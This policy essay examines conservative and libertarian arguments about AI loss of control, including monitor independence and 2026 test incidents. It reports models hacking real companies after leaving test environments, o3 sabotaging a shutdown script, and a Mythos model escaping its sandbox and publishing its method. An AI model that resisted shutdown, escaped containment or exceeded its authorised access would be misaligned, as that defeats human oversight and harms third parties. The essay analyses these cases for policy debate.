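Some technologists expect that no single AI system could take over while equally clever ones had reasons to stop it. This applies to machines the American tradition of controlling power by dividing it, which James Madison defended in Federalist No. 51 when he wrote that "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition". Swanson and Richards attribute to accelerationists the view that people can fight dangerous AI with good AI. In *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023), the science-fiction writer David Brin proposed that AI systems should have separate identities and compete to expose one another's misdeeds, much as rival lawyers and companies do now. If one company's system began stealing money, for example, a bank's system would try to catch it.

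Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, whom Weiss-Blatt and colleagues quote as an example of extreme rhetoric, thinks competition would make matters worse: "Amoral competition among AIs may select for undesirable traits." A company that lets its AI act quickly and without supervision may beat a company that checks every step. The second company must then copy the first or lose its customers. Each company's decision would make sense, but after many rounds the surviving systems would be those best at gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, a result nobody wanted.

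Competition among AI systems would protect humans only if some of those systems reliably worked for us. European empires checked one another's power for centuries, and this did little for the people they colonized.

The checks must also be independent. Suppose five systems monitor an agent and each misses 10% of its dangerous acts. If their mistakes are unrelated, all five will miss only one dangerous act in 100,000. But if their makers trained them on similar data by similar methods, all five could miss the same 10%. The case for competition is therefore stronger when the systems are really different. It is weaker for weapons such as pathogens, because a defender might need months to make a vaccine.

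### Disobedient products

Customers want an accounting agent that follows instructions, so a developer whose agent pursues its own plans will lose them to a competitor. Broughel argues more generally that companies often have strong reasons to fix problems they cause, especially problems that threaten their finances or reputation. He calls this "regulation by markets" and thinks it is usually faster and more precise than government regulation. Unlike a factory, which can save money by polluting a river, an AI company gains nothing from selling a machine it cannot direct.

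Of the five arguments, this one is probably the strongest when applied to everyday failures. Customers notice and complain when an agent deletes the wrong files. They are much less able to notice a system that behaves well in ordinary use and fails only in rare situations, which is where a catastrophe would come from.

A company also cannot lose more than it is worth. If a company worth $500 billion causes $5 trillion of damage, its owners bear at most a tenth of the loss, so they have too little reason to prevent it. They may have good reason to hurry, because the first company to release a more capable model can win customers from its rivals today, while the danger may be years off or never come.

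Markets also reward AI systems for finishing tasks, which is not quite the same as rewarding obedience. A customer may be pleased that an agent got around an obstacle to finish a job, and only later learn that the obstacle was a rule somebody cared about.

### Frazier and Pethokoukis

Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, thinks both sides spend too much time on extremes. In *The AI Future*, an essay that Cato republished in February, Frazier (2026) complains that legislators have listened to predictions of doom and of endless abundance while neglecting duller questions about schools, courts and job training. He mentions that Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, put her "p(doom)", the chance that AI causes a cataclysm, at about 15%. He thinks such estimates are of very little use to officials deciding what to do.

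Frazier wants governments to try policies on a small scale, measure the results and abandon what fails. Laws would have expiry dates and compulsory reviews. Unlike Thierer, who presumes against regulation, Frazier expects governments to do a good deal. His approach suits a technology that changes faster than any committee can follow. It fits loss of control less well, because officials can abandon a failed job-training program but might not be able to recover from a failed rule for containing a superintelligent machine. Frazier doesn't say what evidence would persuade him that a danger was too serious for this method. His plan would be stronger if he did, since regular testing and review could also give people the early warnings that Broughel hopes for.

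James Pethokoukis is more combative. In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement* (Pethokoukis, 2026), he wrote in September that people across the political spectrum dislike the risk and disruption of a dynamic economy, and that their calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence were "inevitable". Dislike of change may well explain why some of them want a ban, but it doesn't show whether the danger they fear is real.

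Two weeks later, in *Less ‘Dune,’ more ‘Foundation’*, Pethokoukis (2026) blamed science fiction for fears about AI. He noted that 63% of Americans in a Politico poll thought AI could one day destroy humanity, and argued that AI's critics had taken their ideas from Frank Herbert's *Dune*, in which humans destroy all thinking machines and ban new ones. He prefers Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, whose hero, Hari Seldon, uses the mathematics of mass behavior to foresee a series of crises. Each crisis looks like the end, but larger forces are already leading to recovery, and the greater danger is that frightened people will act rashly. Pethokoukis thinks America is in a similar position after two decades of slow growth, and that AI could rescue it.

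The economic part of this argument is serious, because a country that gives up years of faster growth also gives up medical research and much else. The comparison with Asimov is weaker. Seldon's followers can be patient because he has already calculated that things will turn out fine, and nobody has done this for AI. The novels also give people who fear superintelligence a very good example in the Mule, a mutant who disrupts the plan because Seldon's mathematics could not predict a single individual with powers nobody had seen before.

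### The 2026 test incidents

During this debate, AI models broke into the systems of real companies. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models did this during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation, but the tests were mistakenly connected to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

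Other companies had similar accidents. Meta confirmed one, which CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed that its model had entered real companies' systems too, and The Indian Express counted three companies in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). OpenAI's agents also broke out of a test environment.

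A skeptic can fairly say that these were human mistakes, since the testers had asked the models to hack, told them that nothing was real and left them a way out of the test environment. There is no sign that the companies were unable to stop the models, so the incidents were not loss of control in the full sense. On the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed, they look like "deviations", which are harmful but easy to contain.

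The commentator Andrew Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, took roughly this line about the public reaction. He called anxiety about AI rational, but described the conversation in the ten days before his September 18 article as "absurd and irresponsible" and one popular account of the OpenAI case as a "sci-fi rendition". After Anthropic's disclosures, Pethokoukis stressed the harm done by fear, and Schlott stressed the lessons of history. Sharp's complaint fits the panic cycle's prediction that frightening stories will spread faster than careful ones. But the panic cycle cannot explain why models from four companies crossed boundaries that their developers wanted them to stay within.

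The incidents most seriously weaken the claim that loss of control is purely hypothetical. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues asked policymakers to look at actual harms, and Broughel expected early signs before any disaster. Intrusions into real companies are actual harms, though fairly small, and it is hard to think of a better candidate for an early sign than a model that ignores evidence that it has left its test environment. The incidents do not provide a base rate for extinction, so Broughel's warning about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses still holds.

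These incidents also weaken Ball's suggestion that developers and customers can limit what agents know, because the models reached systems nobody had meant to give them access to. But they don't refute his broader claim, since breaking into a few companies is very different from running the world, and the models gained no lasting power by doing it.

The evidence on companies' incentives is mixed. Anthropic published an unflattering account of its own models, as one might expect of a company that values its reputation. But the models' fault was doing what the testers asked with too little regard for anything else, not the kind of disobedience that free-market writers have in mind, and customers may not punish that fault until it hurts them. The incidents did not directly test the hope that AI systems will check one another, but they suggest that models from different companies can share a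 weakness, which could make one less reliable as a guard against another.

In October 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which examined the company's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. This gives free-market skeptics some evidence to cite against anyone who says disaster is already close.

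METR's reasons are less comforting. It thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and it gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. This fits Ball's view that intelligence has not yet turned into power, but it counts against his confidence in alignment, and the reassurance will last only until the models improve. METR's assessment also bears on the argument that companies will police themselves. Anthropic has as much reason as any company to show that its models are safe, yet METR called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR was also not confident that the methods in use would detect a higher risk, and Broughel's plan to wait for early signs depends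 on detecting it.

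## When do free-market writers accept a government role?

A person can believe that AI might escape human control and still oppose government action to prevent it, on the grounds that the government might do more harm than the AI. Free-market writers made this argument about other catastrophes long before frontier AI existed. The argument is about governments, so tests of AI models cannot refute it.

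### Fear of a world government

The economist Bryan Caplan wrote "The Totalitarian Threat" for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a collection that also covers asteroids, nanotechnology and AI. Totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, and Caplan asked why the worst of them had not lasted longer.

He attributed the softening of totalitarian regimes mostly to succession. Stalin and Mao stayed secure in power while millions starved. After they died, new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can hide the outside world from its future leaders, but then it stops learning from other countries and falls behind them. A world government would avoid this dilemma. Its officials would have no better society to compare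 it with, and it could stagnate for centuries because no rival could conquer it.

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will arise in the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand years. His estimate falls to 0.1% if the number of countries does not decrease, and rises to 25% if it drops to one. Technology changes his estimate less. If genetic screening for personality became cheap and accurate, he would put the chance at 3% if parents could use it freely and 10% under extensive government regulation, because a state could use screening to breed out dissent.

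Bryan Caplan feared that "overblown doomsday worries" would become an excuse for world government, since a threat that looks too big for any one country makes a world authority look reasonable. But he granted that if humanity really is doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* adds an objection that matters a great deal to libertarians, that nobody could escape a bad world government by emigrating.

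By Caplan's estimates, moving from many countries to one adds about 25 percentage points to the risk of lasting tyranny. Someone who thinks such tyranny is as bad as extinction should therefore accept a world government only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 25 points. If the risk of an AI cataclysm is 15%, as Lina Khan estimated, a world government would fail this test even if it removed the whole risk. Caplan admitted that his figures involved guesswork, so the comparison is inconclusive. But an American law on testing AI models would leave the number of countries unchanged, and Caplan put the risk of lasting tyranny in that case at 0.1%, which gives little reason to oppose such a law.

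Caplan wrote in a 2008 Econlib post that he had "never lost a night's sleep" worrying that campaigns to stop climate change or asteroid strikes might turn totalitarian. A reader pointed out that asteroid watchers were asking for only a few tens of millions of dollars for telescopes and computers.

Doing nothing could also lead to a world government. In a 2006 paper that Caplan discusses in a footnote, Bostrom suggested that a country with a breakthrough in AI might use it to subjugate the others. Caplan thought modern communications would prevent any country from keeping such a breakthrough to itself long enough to do so. If he was wrong, an unregulated race to build AI could produce the world state he wanted to avoid.

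Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, expresses this worry in religious terms. At Oxford in 2023, he suggested that people should perhaps fear "the one-world totalitarian state more than Armageddon", according to The New Republic's *What’s Up With Peter Thiel’s Obsession With the Antichrist?*. Joe Lonsdale's *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* quotes his later remark that the Antichrist, the tyrant of Christian prophecy, would take over the world by talking about existential risk "nonstop". Thiel developed the idea in four lectures and then in an essay for the religious journal First Things. A writer for the libertarian magazine Reason found the lectures mostly congenial in *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025).

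Caplan allowed that a warning of doom might be true and said what would follow if it were. Thiel's version leaves this out. If constant talk of existential risk is itself the mark of a would-be tyrant, people have no way to tell a true warning from a false one. This problem is more serious than Fortune's (2026) objection that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel, since his self-interest does not make him wrong.

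### Ball's four reasons

Dean Ball deeply fears state control of AI, but he concludes that libertarians should support some regulation. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, a May 2026 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he calls the state "a kind of tragic necessity" and says that he opposes almost all AI regulation. He rejects laws on algorithmic discrimination, pricing and misinformation, as well as taxes to protect jobs from AI and any pause or ban on development. He is also skeptical of existential risk. He supports regulation only for catastrophic risks, which he defines as extremely damaging events that people cause by misusing an advanced AI system.

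His first reason for the exception is that mass death and destruction are very bad. His second is that national defense is one of the main purposes of the state, so a libertarian who accepts an army has already accepted the principle. His third is that a company has too little reason to prevent a disaster that would do more damage than the company is worth. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for governing AI, makes the same point more broadly, listing national-security risks among the harms to outsiders that markets handle poorly.

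Ball thinks the fourth reason may be the most important. Once AI models can be used as weapons, the national-security agencies will get involved whether libertarians like it or not. He expects officials to "go nuts" when they understand what the technology can do, and to try to keep it for themselves and people they trust. That would give the government an unprecedented instrument of tyranny and deprive everyone else of the benefits.

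This last reason applies public choice theory, since it assumes that officials will seek power when they see a chance, so it should appeal to libertarians who find the first three unpersuasive. Even someone who thinks the danger from AI is imaginary could accept this reason, as long as officials believe the danger is real.

Ball complains that most libertarians who share his fear of state power have responded by denying that catastrophic risks exist. He thinks denial gains them, at best, "a little time before Leviathan wakes." If a crisis comes, he argues, frightened officials will write the rules in a hurry, and people who spent years denying the problem will have nothing to offer them. He wants skeptics of state power to define a narrow role for government early. His own plan would place private oversight bodies between the state and AI companies.

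One reader of Ball's essay worried that even a light check before release could become full government control under a later administration, which would inherit an office, a staff and a precedent. Adam Thierer, like Ball, fears that outcome. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, he warns that nationalization would put AI in the hands of a small group of officials and well-connected companies, who would focus on pleasing politicians. He and Ball disagree mainly about whether a limited law would prevent such control or make it easier to impose.

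Another objection is that Ball has the cause backward, because warnings may attract government involvement more than denials do. On the blog Marginal Revolution (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen quoted a writer who argued that an industry that compares its product to nuclear weapons and keeps asking for oversight "cannot be surprised" when the military takes it seriously.

Cowen agrees with Ball about what officials will do. In March 2026 he wrote that he trusts private companies with powerful AI more than any government, but that a federal government with no say "will lunge and take over the whole thing". He therefore wants methods of "perpetual interference" that improve safety somewhat and give the government some control and some feeling of control, but not too much of either. Ball quotes this with approval.

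Cowen thought the United States already had something of the kind. AI companies kept the security agencies informed about their progress and had good reason to show the agencies fairly safe products, because an alarmed agency could ask the president or Congress for formal rules. This informal system could adapt much faster than legislation. Cowen noted that a law passed in 2024 would already have been badly out of date. But he did not expect the system to last, because sooner or later somebody would demand a formal answer about what was allowed.

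The "feeling of control" is the weakest part of his formula. A measure that reassures officials without giving them real control might work until the first serious accident, but officials would probably rush to take real control after that. An informal system also puts no limits on the government, which matters to anyone who distrusts government.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it because of its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to selected organizations so they could secure their own software. Anthropic warned that Mythos could disable systems that banks, power plants and armed forces rely on.

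This changed the debate on the right, because a company was now withholding a finished product it could have sold. The Foundation for American Innovation responded on April 19 with *No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch* (2026). Ball cited AI's hacking abilities as proof that catastrophic misuse was no longer hypothetical. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that the administration had begun to revive the idea of reviewing models before release, which some of its officials had mocked. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* agreed that Mythos had moved AI risk "from theory to reality for many", but warned against letting the alarm concentrate power.

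The practical gain was less clear than the alarm suggested. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not establish how much better Mythos was at finding them. Defenders also gained less than they hoped, since attackers can still use a flaw that nobody has repaired. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

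David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, said at first that Anthropic had a "boy who cried wolf" problem. A few weeks later he said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos and praised OpenAI for releasing it broadly. Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, argued that the country had a "cyber" problem, not a "Mythos" problem, because other companies would soon have similar models. Similar models from rivals make Mythos less exceptional, but they also weaken the argument that companies will police themselves. Anthropic's restraint is a good example of what James Broughel calls regulation by markets, but it could protect the public for only a few weeks if a rival was about to sell something similar.

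The White House also intervened in how Anthropic deployed Mythos. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, however, no law gave the White House specific authority to block a model. Ball called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

In June the government went further and used export controls to bar everyone except Americans from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic had released Fable as a version of Mythos with strict safeguards, and a few days later officials heard of a "jailbreak", a way around some of them. They demanded that Anthropic withdraw Fable, and imposed the controls when it did not. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it took both models down for everyone. In *Leviathan Waking*, Ball pointed out that this happened within weeks of an executive order that expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

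Cowen, who sits on an Anthropic advisory board, wrote in *A Dangerous Turn in AI* that the ban could "cripple AI progress". He also reported that Anthropic denied the jailbreak. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Ball explained that companies earn back much of the enormous cost of training a model in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay costs them money. The ban was temporary, and by November the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had tested a newer version of Fable (*Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, 2026).

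The episode strongly supports Ball's prediction that the state would act. It is weaker evidence that denial makes the intervention worse. An administration that had played down the danger improvised, as he would expect. But the company it shut down was the one that had warned most loudly about its own product, which fits the rival theory that warnings make government control more likely.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

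Ball's fear of the security agencies also came from a fight between the department and Anthropic that began before Mythos. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the history. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In fall 2025 the department told Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It thought that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI would make possible.

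On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the government. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

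Under free-market principles, the department, like any customer, could reject a product if it disliked the terms. Anthropic accepted this and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. But forbidding other companies to trade with Anthropic is a punishment, and forcing it to sell would be close to the takeover that Ball fears. The two threats were also hard to reconcile, because one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential.

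Anthropic sued in two courts under two laws. On August 27 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it due process. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its only remaining reason was distrust of a company that had criticized it in public. The court agreed that the department was free to choose another vendor.

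The federal appeals court in Washington reached a different conclusion about a parallel designation, ruling 2-1 on September 25 that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

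Libertarian organizations mostly supported Anthropic. Cato joined a brief with the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group. In California, FIRE (2026) argued that protecting Anthropic's First Amendment rights would protect all Americans. Ball and the Foundation for American Innovation filed another brief, which the China hawk Michael Sobolik later joined. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation filed its own. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Kevin Frazier (2026) criticized the appeals court more narrowly, for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words described different threats.

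The America First Policy Institute makes the main conservative case for the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. The institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. It argued that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier who can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, a post on a conservative blog, Leslie Eastman (2026) wrote that the court had affirmed Hegseth's central point. Cowen declined to take a side and thought everyone would have been better off settling the matter in private.

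The institute is right that voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. However, two limits in a contract did not give the company command of the army. The California court found that Anthropic had no technological means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used Claude. The accountability argument is a good reason for the department to buy from another company, but a much weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude in its civilian business.

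The dispute bears out the fear that security officials will use sweeping powers to get the AI they want. It also complicates the case for putting the state in charge of AI to prevent a catastrophe. The government demanded fewer restrictions than the company wanted, which suggests that the state may be less cautious than the developer.

### Misuse, loss of control and AI agents

Misuse fits free-market principles fairly easily because somebody is committing a crime. A person who uses a model to attack a hospital is an aggressor, and even Murray Rothbard would allow others to resist an aggressor by force. Hackers and terrorists already exist, so the case for stopping them does not depend on a forecast about future machines. Loss of control, by contrast, may involve no aggressor. Its causes may lie inside systems that their developers do not fully understand, and its best-known remedy, a worldwide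 halt, raises Caplan's worry about world government.

However, libertarians usually want to punish the person who commits a crime with a gun and leave the manufacturer alone. A rule that requires an AI company to prevent its customers' crimes departs from this, so Ball has to defend it mainly by pointing to the scale of the possible harm.

In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, a reply to one of Ball's posts, Kristian Stout (2026) grants that AI is risky, as electricity and teenage drivers are. He thinks the harder question is "where the risk attaches" and whether a proposed rule targets that point. The risk might attach to a power company's outdated software in a cyberattack, or to the laboratory that sells the DNA for a pathogen. Rules in those places would help no matter which AI model the attacker used. But if an AI system acts against its operators' wishes, the fault lies in the model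 or in how its operators run it. By Stout's test, loss of control could be a better reason than misuse to regulate AI developers.

AI agents make the distinction harder to maintain. Suppose a criminal tells an agent to rob one bank, and the agent shuts down a national payment network to cover its tracks. The criminal began the attack, but no person chose the catastrophe that resulted. Or suppose a company asks an agent to test the company's defenses and, without anyone misusing it, the agent breaks into a hospital's systems instead, much as Claude broke into real companies during the 2026 tests. The victims would have to deal with an intrusion either way, and they might not be able to tell which kind it was.

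Ball sets aside the idea that an AI will "have a desire to kill or enslave humanity", but neither of these agents needs such a desire to cause harm, and most of his reasons for a government role still apply to them. The damage would be just as bad, the company would have the same weak incentives, and the security agencies would be just as alarmed. The national defense argument fits less well when there is no enemy, though governments also protect people from floods. Ball can therefore exclude accidents by agents only if he thinks they are unlikely to become catastrophic, and the tests have made that harder to assume.

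Two conservative judges have treated an unpredictable model as a security problem. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that, at the hearing in Anthropic's appeal, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". They were considering what the government may refuse to buy, a much smaller power than regulating what everyone else may use. But their concern did not depend on anyone misusing the model, and it would apply equally to Anthropic's competitors.

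Many precautions work against both dangers for agents already on sale. Testers can measure how well an agent hacks, and operators can keep a reliable way to shut it down. The distinction matters more before release. Outsiders cannot misuse a model until they have access to it, so a rule against misuse can wait until the company is ready to sell. An agent at work inside the company that built it could go wrong months earlier, and a rule that covers only misuse would leave the company to handle that alone.

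## Why do populist and social conservatives take loss of control seriously?

Dean Ball's case for a government role covers people misusing AI but not AI systems going wrong on their own. Populist and social conservatives seldom make that distinction. Most of them first worried about AI because of lost jobs and chatbots that harm children. They had already stopped trusting technology companies, so they readily doubted that these companies could keep control of a machine smarter than its makers.

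Populist and social conservatives have three separate reasons, which lead to different policies. People who fear corporate power should be satisfied if someone accountable takes charge of AI. People who think it is wrong to create a rival or successor to man will object no matter who is in charge. People who want to protect things nobody could rebuild may eventually accept AI if it comes slowly enough for them to find out what it does.

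### Distrust of the companies

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute makes the argument about corporate power in a May 2026 Washington Examiner essay, *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous*. He writes that conservatives have traditionally passed laws to protect what markets neglect, such as the family, working-class wages and national security. A few AI companies control the best models, the largest datasets and the computers a competitor would need, and he does not expect firms that maximize profit to protect privacy or civil liberties. Washington regulated social media too late, after the companies had entrenched themselves. He therefore calls doing nothing about AI "a very risky gamble".

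Thayer raises loss of control mainly by using AI companies' own words as evidence against them. He writes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic fears his company has developed the most serious national security threat in a century, and sees a 25% chance that the technology destroys humanity. He adds that OpenAI's model o3 refused to shut down when its creators ordered it to, and that Anthropic's Mythos escaped from its sandbox, a sealed-off computer, and boasted about it online.

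All four claims have a real source, but Thayer makes each more alarming than the original. Amodei's remark about national security comes from his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he imagined a "country of geniuses" appearing in a data center around 2027 and asked how a security official would describe it. He was not describing anything Anthropic had built. The 25% comes from an Axios event in September 2025, where Amodei gave that as the chance of things going "really, really badly". That would include a lasting dictatorship as well as extinction.

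The order to o3 came from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous behavior, not from o3's creators. Palisade's researchers gave the model some mathematics problems and warned it that the computer would shut down partway through. When they also told it to allow the shutdown, it sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 runs out of 100. According to Anthropic's report on Mythos, a tester had told an early version of the model to try to escape and send a researcher a message, so it was following instructions when it escaped. It also posted details of its method on public websites, which nobody had asked it to do.

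One model sometimes disabled a shutdown script after being plainly told to leave it alone, and another did more than its testers wanted. Neither result supports a 25% chance of extinction, but Thayer's main argument requires only that companies are selling products they cannot fully direct. The essay's slant may come from a legal brief, since lawyers write briefs to make the other side look bad. Thayer probably reused part of one, because the essay at one point calls Anthropic "Petitioner", the term for a party that brings a case to an appeals court, and his institute sided with the government against Anthropic in such a case.

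Although he quotes odds of extinction, he proposes a mild remedy of "clear rules around transparency, accountability, and fair access", without heavy-handed regulation. Transparency could help outsiders notice a model that resists shutdown. Fair access might make matters worse if it means helping more companies build powerful models, because a government can watch three developers more easily than thirty. Populists who want to break up the AI industry face the same problem, since a breakup would leave more companies to supervise.

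Joe Allen, who wrote *Dark Aeon*, is more worried about the machines themselves. On September 9 he debated Joe Lonsdale, an investor who co-founded the software company Palantir, before a hard-right audience in Dallas. Smith (2026), in *AI loses a Dallas debate*, quotes Allen calling the data center an "incubator for algorithmic immigrants". Allen said these immigrants had "already broken out and invaded other companies" and were "out of control".

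This comparison is a misleading description of the 2026 test incidents, because the models were following testers' instructions to hack something. But it shifts the burden of proof. Allen's listeners mostly think a nation may turn newcomers away without proving that any of them will commit a crime. If AI agents are newcomers too, the people who want to admit them must show that they are safe, which reverses Adam Thierer's presumption in favor of new technology. The comparison also echoes an old populist complaint about employers who import cheap labor and leave everyone else to live with the results.

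### A rival to man

Many Jews and Christians believe, following Genesis, that God made human beings in his image. On this view, people have dignity because of who made them, not how clever they are, so a machine that outperformed everyone at everything would still matter less than a newborn child.

Some technologists disagree. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in a 2023 talk that AI will succeed humanity and that people should plan for the succession instead of resisting it. If a company deliberately handed the future to its machines, the result would be an existential catastrophe for everyone else. It would not be loss of control in the usual sense, because the machines would be doing what their operators wanted. The religious objection still applies to this danger, which tests of whether an AI obeys its operators would miss.

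Children also replace their parents, so a critic may ask what is wrong with an artificial successor. The theologian Oliver O'Donovan suggested an answer in *Begotten or Made?* (1984), a book about artificial reproduction. People beget children who are like them and equal to them, but they make things that are unlike them and at their disposal. A superintelligent machine would be unlike people, as other made things are, but it would no longer be at their disposal.

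In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis connected this worry to the one about corporate power. He argued that what people call man's power over nature is the power of some men over others, and that a generation able to remake its descendants would rule them. His argument applies with little change if the "conditioners", his name for the people who do the remaking, are the staff of an AI company.

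Swanson and Richards of the Heritage Foundation write that policymakers should discourage "an anti-human God complex". The phrase comes at the end of a passage on synthetic biology that warns about the destruction of embryos and a "eugenic arms race" for perfect babies and super soldiers. In the same sentence, they apply the phrase to AI and call for more "life-enhancing innovation", but they give no example from AI. They reject a pause in AI development because they want America to stay ahead of its adversaries. However, they strongly object to the industry's dream of a future in which machines do all the work, which they think would almost certainly be dystopian because people need meaningful work to be happy.

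Swanson and Richards also quote Pope Leo XIV, who devoted his first encyclical (a papal letter on Catholic teaching), *Magnifica Humanitas*, to AI and the human person. He reportedly took his name from Leo XIII, whose encyclical *Rerum Novarum* (1891) responded to the Industrial Revolution by defending both private property and workers' rights. Leo XIV writes that "it is necessary to establish adequate regulatory tools" to curb the distorting effects of technological power, and then that "the issue is not limited to regulation". Swanson and Richards take this as support for their own advice to resist the urge to "act first and ask questions later". Their reading relies heavily on the second half of the passage, and a populist could as easily cite the first half to argue for regulation.

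The pope also warns against confusing access to data with intelligence, which for him involves openness to the ultimate questions of life. A machine without this kind of intelligence can still be a threat, since a program can find a flaw in a power station's software without any such openness. The Vatican's 2025 note *Antiqua et Nova* denies that AI has intelligence in the human sense, but still warns that autonomous weapons could threaten humanity's survival.

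The religious objection is less helpful for deciding where AI development should stop. A superintelligence might rival man in a way that an accounting agent does not, but companies get from one to the other by small improvements, and scripture has no rule for which improvement goes too far. People outside these faiths may also reject the premise, though many of them dislike the idea of a successor to humanity for other reasons.

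### Things nobody can rebuild

Edmund Burke described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. On this view, the living hold their country in trust and may not gamble with it just because the odds look good. Burke wanted "infinite caution" before anyone pulled down an institution that had served people tolerably well for ages. The philosopher Roger Scruton similarly wrote in *How to Be a Conservative* (2014) that good things are "easily destroyed, but not easily created".

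This argument holds even if disaster is unlikely. Suppose that building a superintelligence now has a 95% chance of bringing society 100 units of benefit and a 5% chance of a disaster that does 1,000 units of harm. The expected gain is 95 minus 50, or 45, so building it is a good bet. Now suppose that ten years of research would reveal whether the machine is safe, and that the delay reduces the benefit to 80. Society would then build only if the machine turned out to be safe, for an expected gain of 76, so waiting is the better bet. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out a general version of this argument in 1974, for wild land that development would destroy forever.

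Waiting helps only if people learn something in the meantime. If they learn nothing in ten years, society faces the same risk for a smaller benefit, and the expected gain falls to 26. A Burkean who wants delay should therefore also want a lot of safety research.

Burke's caution also applies to sweeping remedies such as a worldwide prohibition, and he wrote that a state without the means of change has no means of conserving itself. Letting people invent things is also an American tradition. Burke's principles fit slow, reversible steps better than either a race or a permanent ban.

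### The proposed ban on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". According to the Marketing AI Institute, the ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Steve Bannon signed the statement, as did the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Democratic official Susan Rice, and Prince Harry.

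The demand for public buy-in suits a populist because it would give ordinary people a say they lack now. A Burkean can favor the demand for scientific consensus because it makes the length of the delay depend on what people learn. The terms fit the religious objection less well, because the ban would end if scientists and the public were both satisfied, and somebody could then build the successor.

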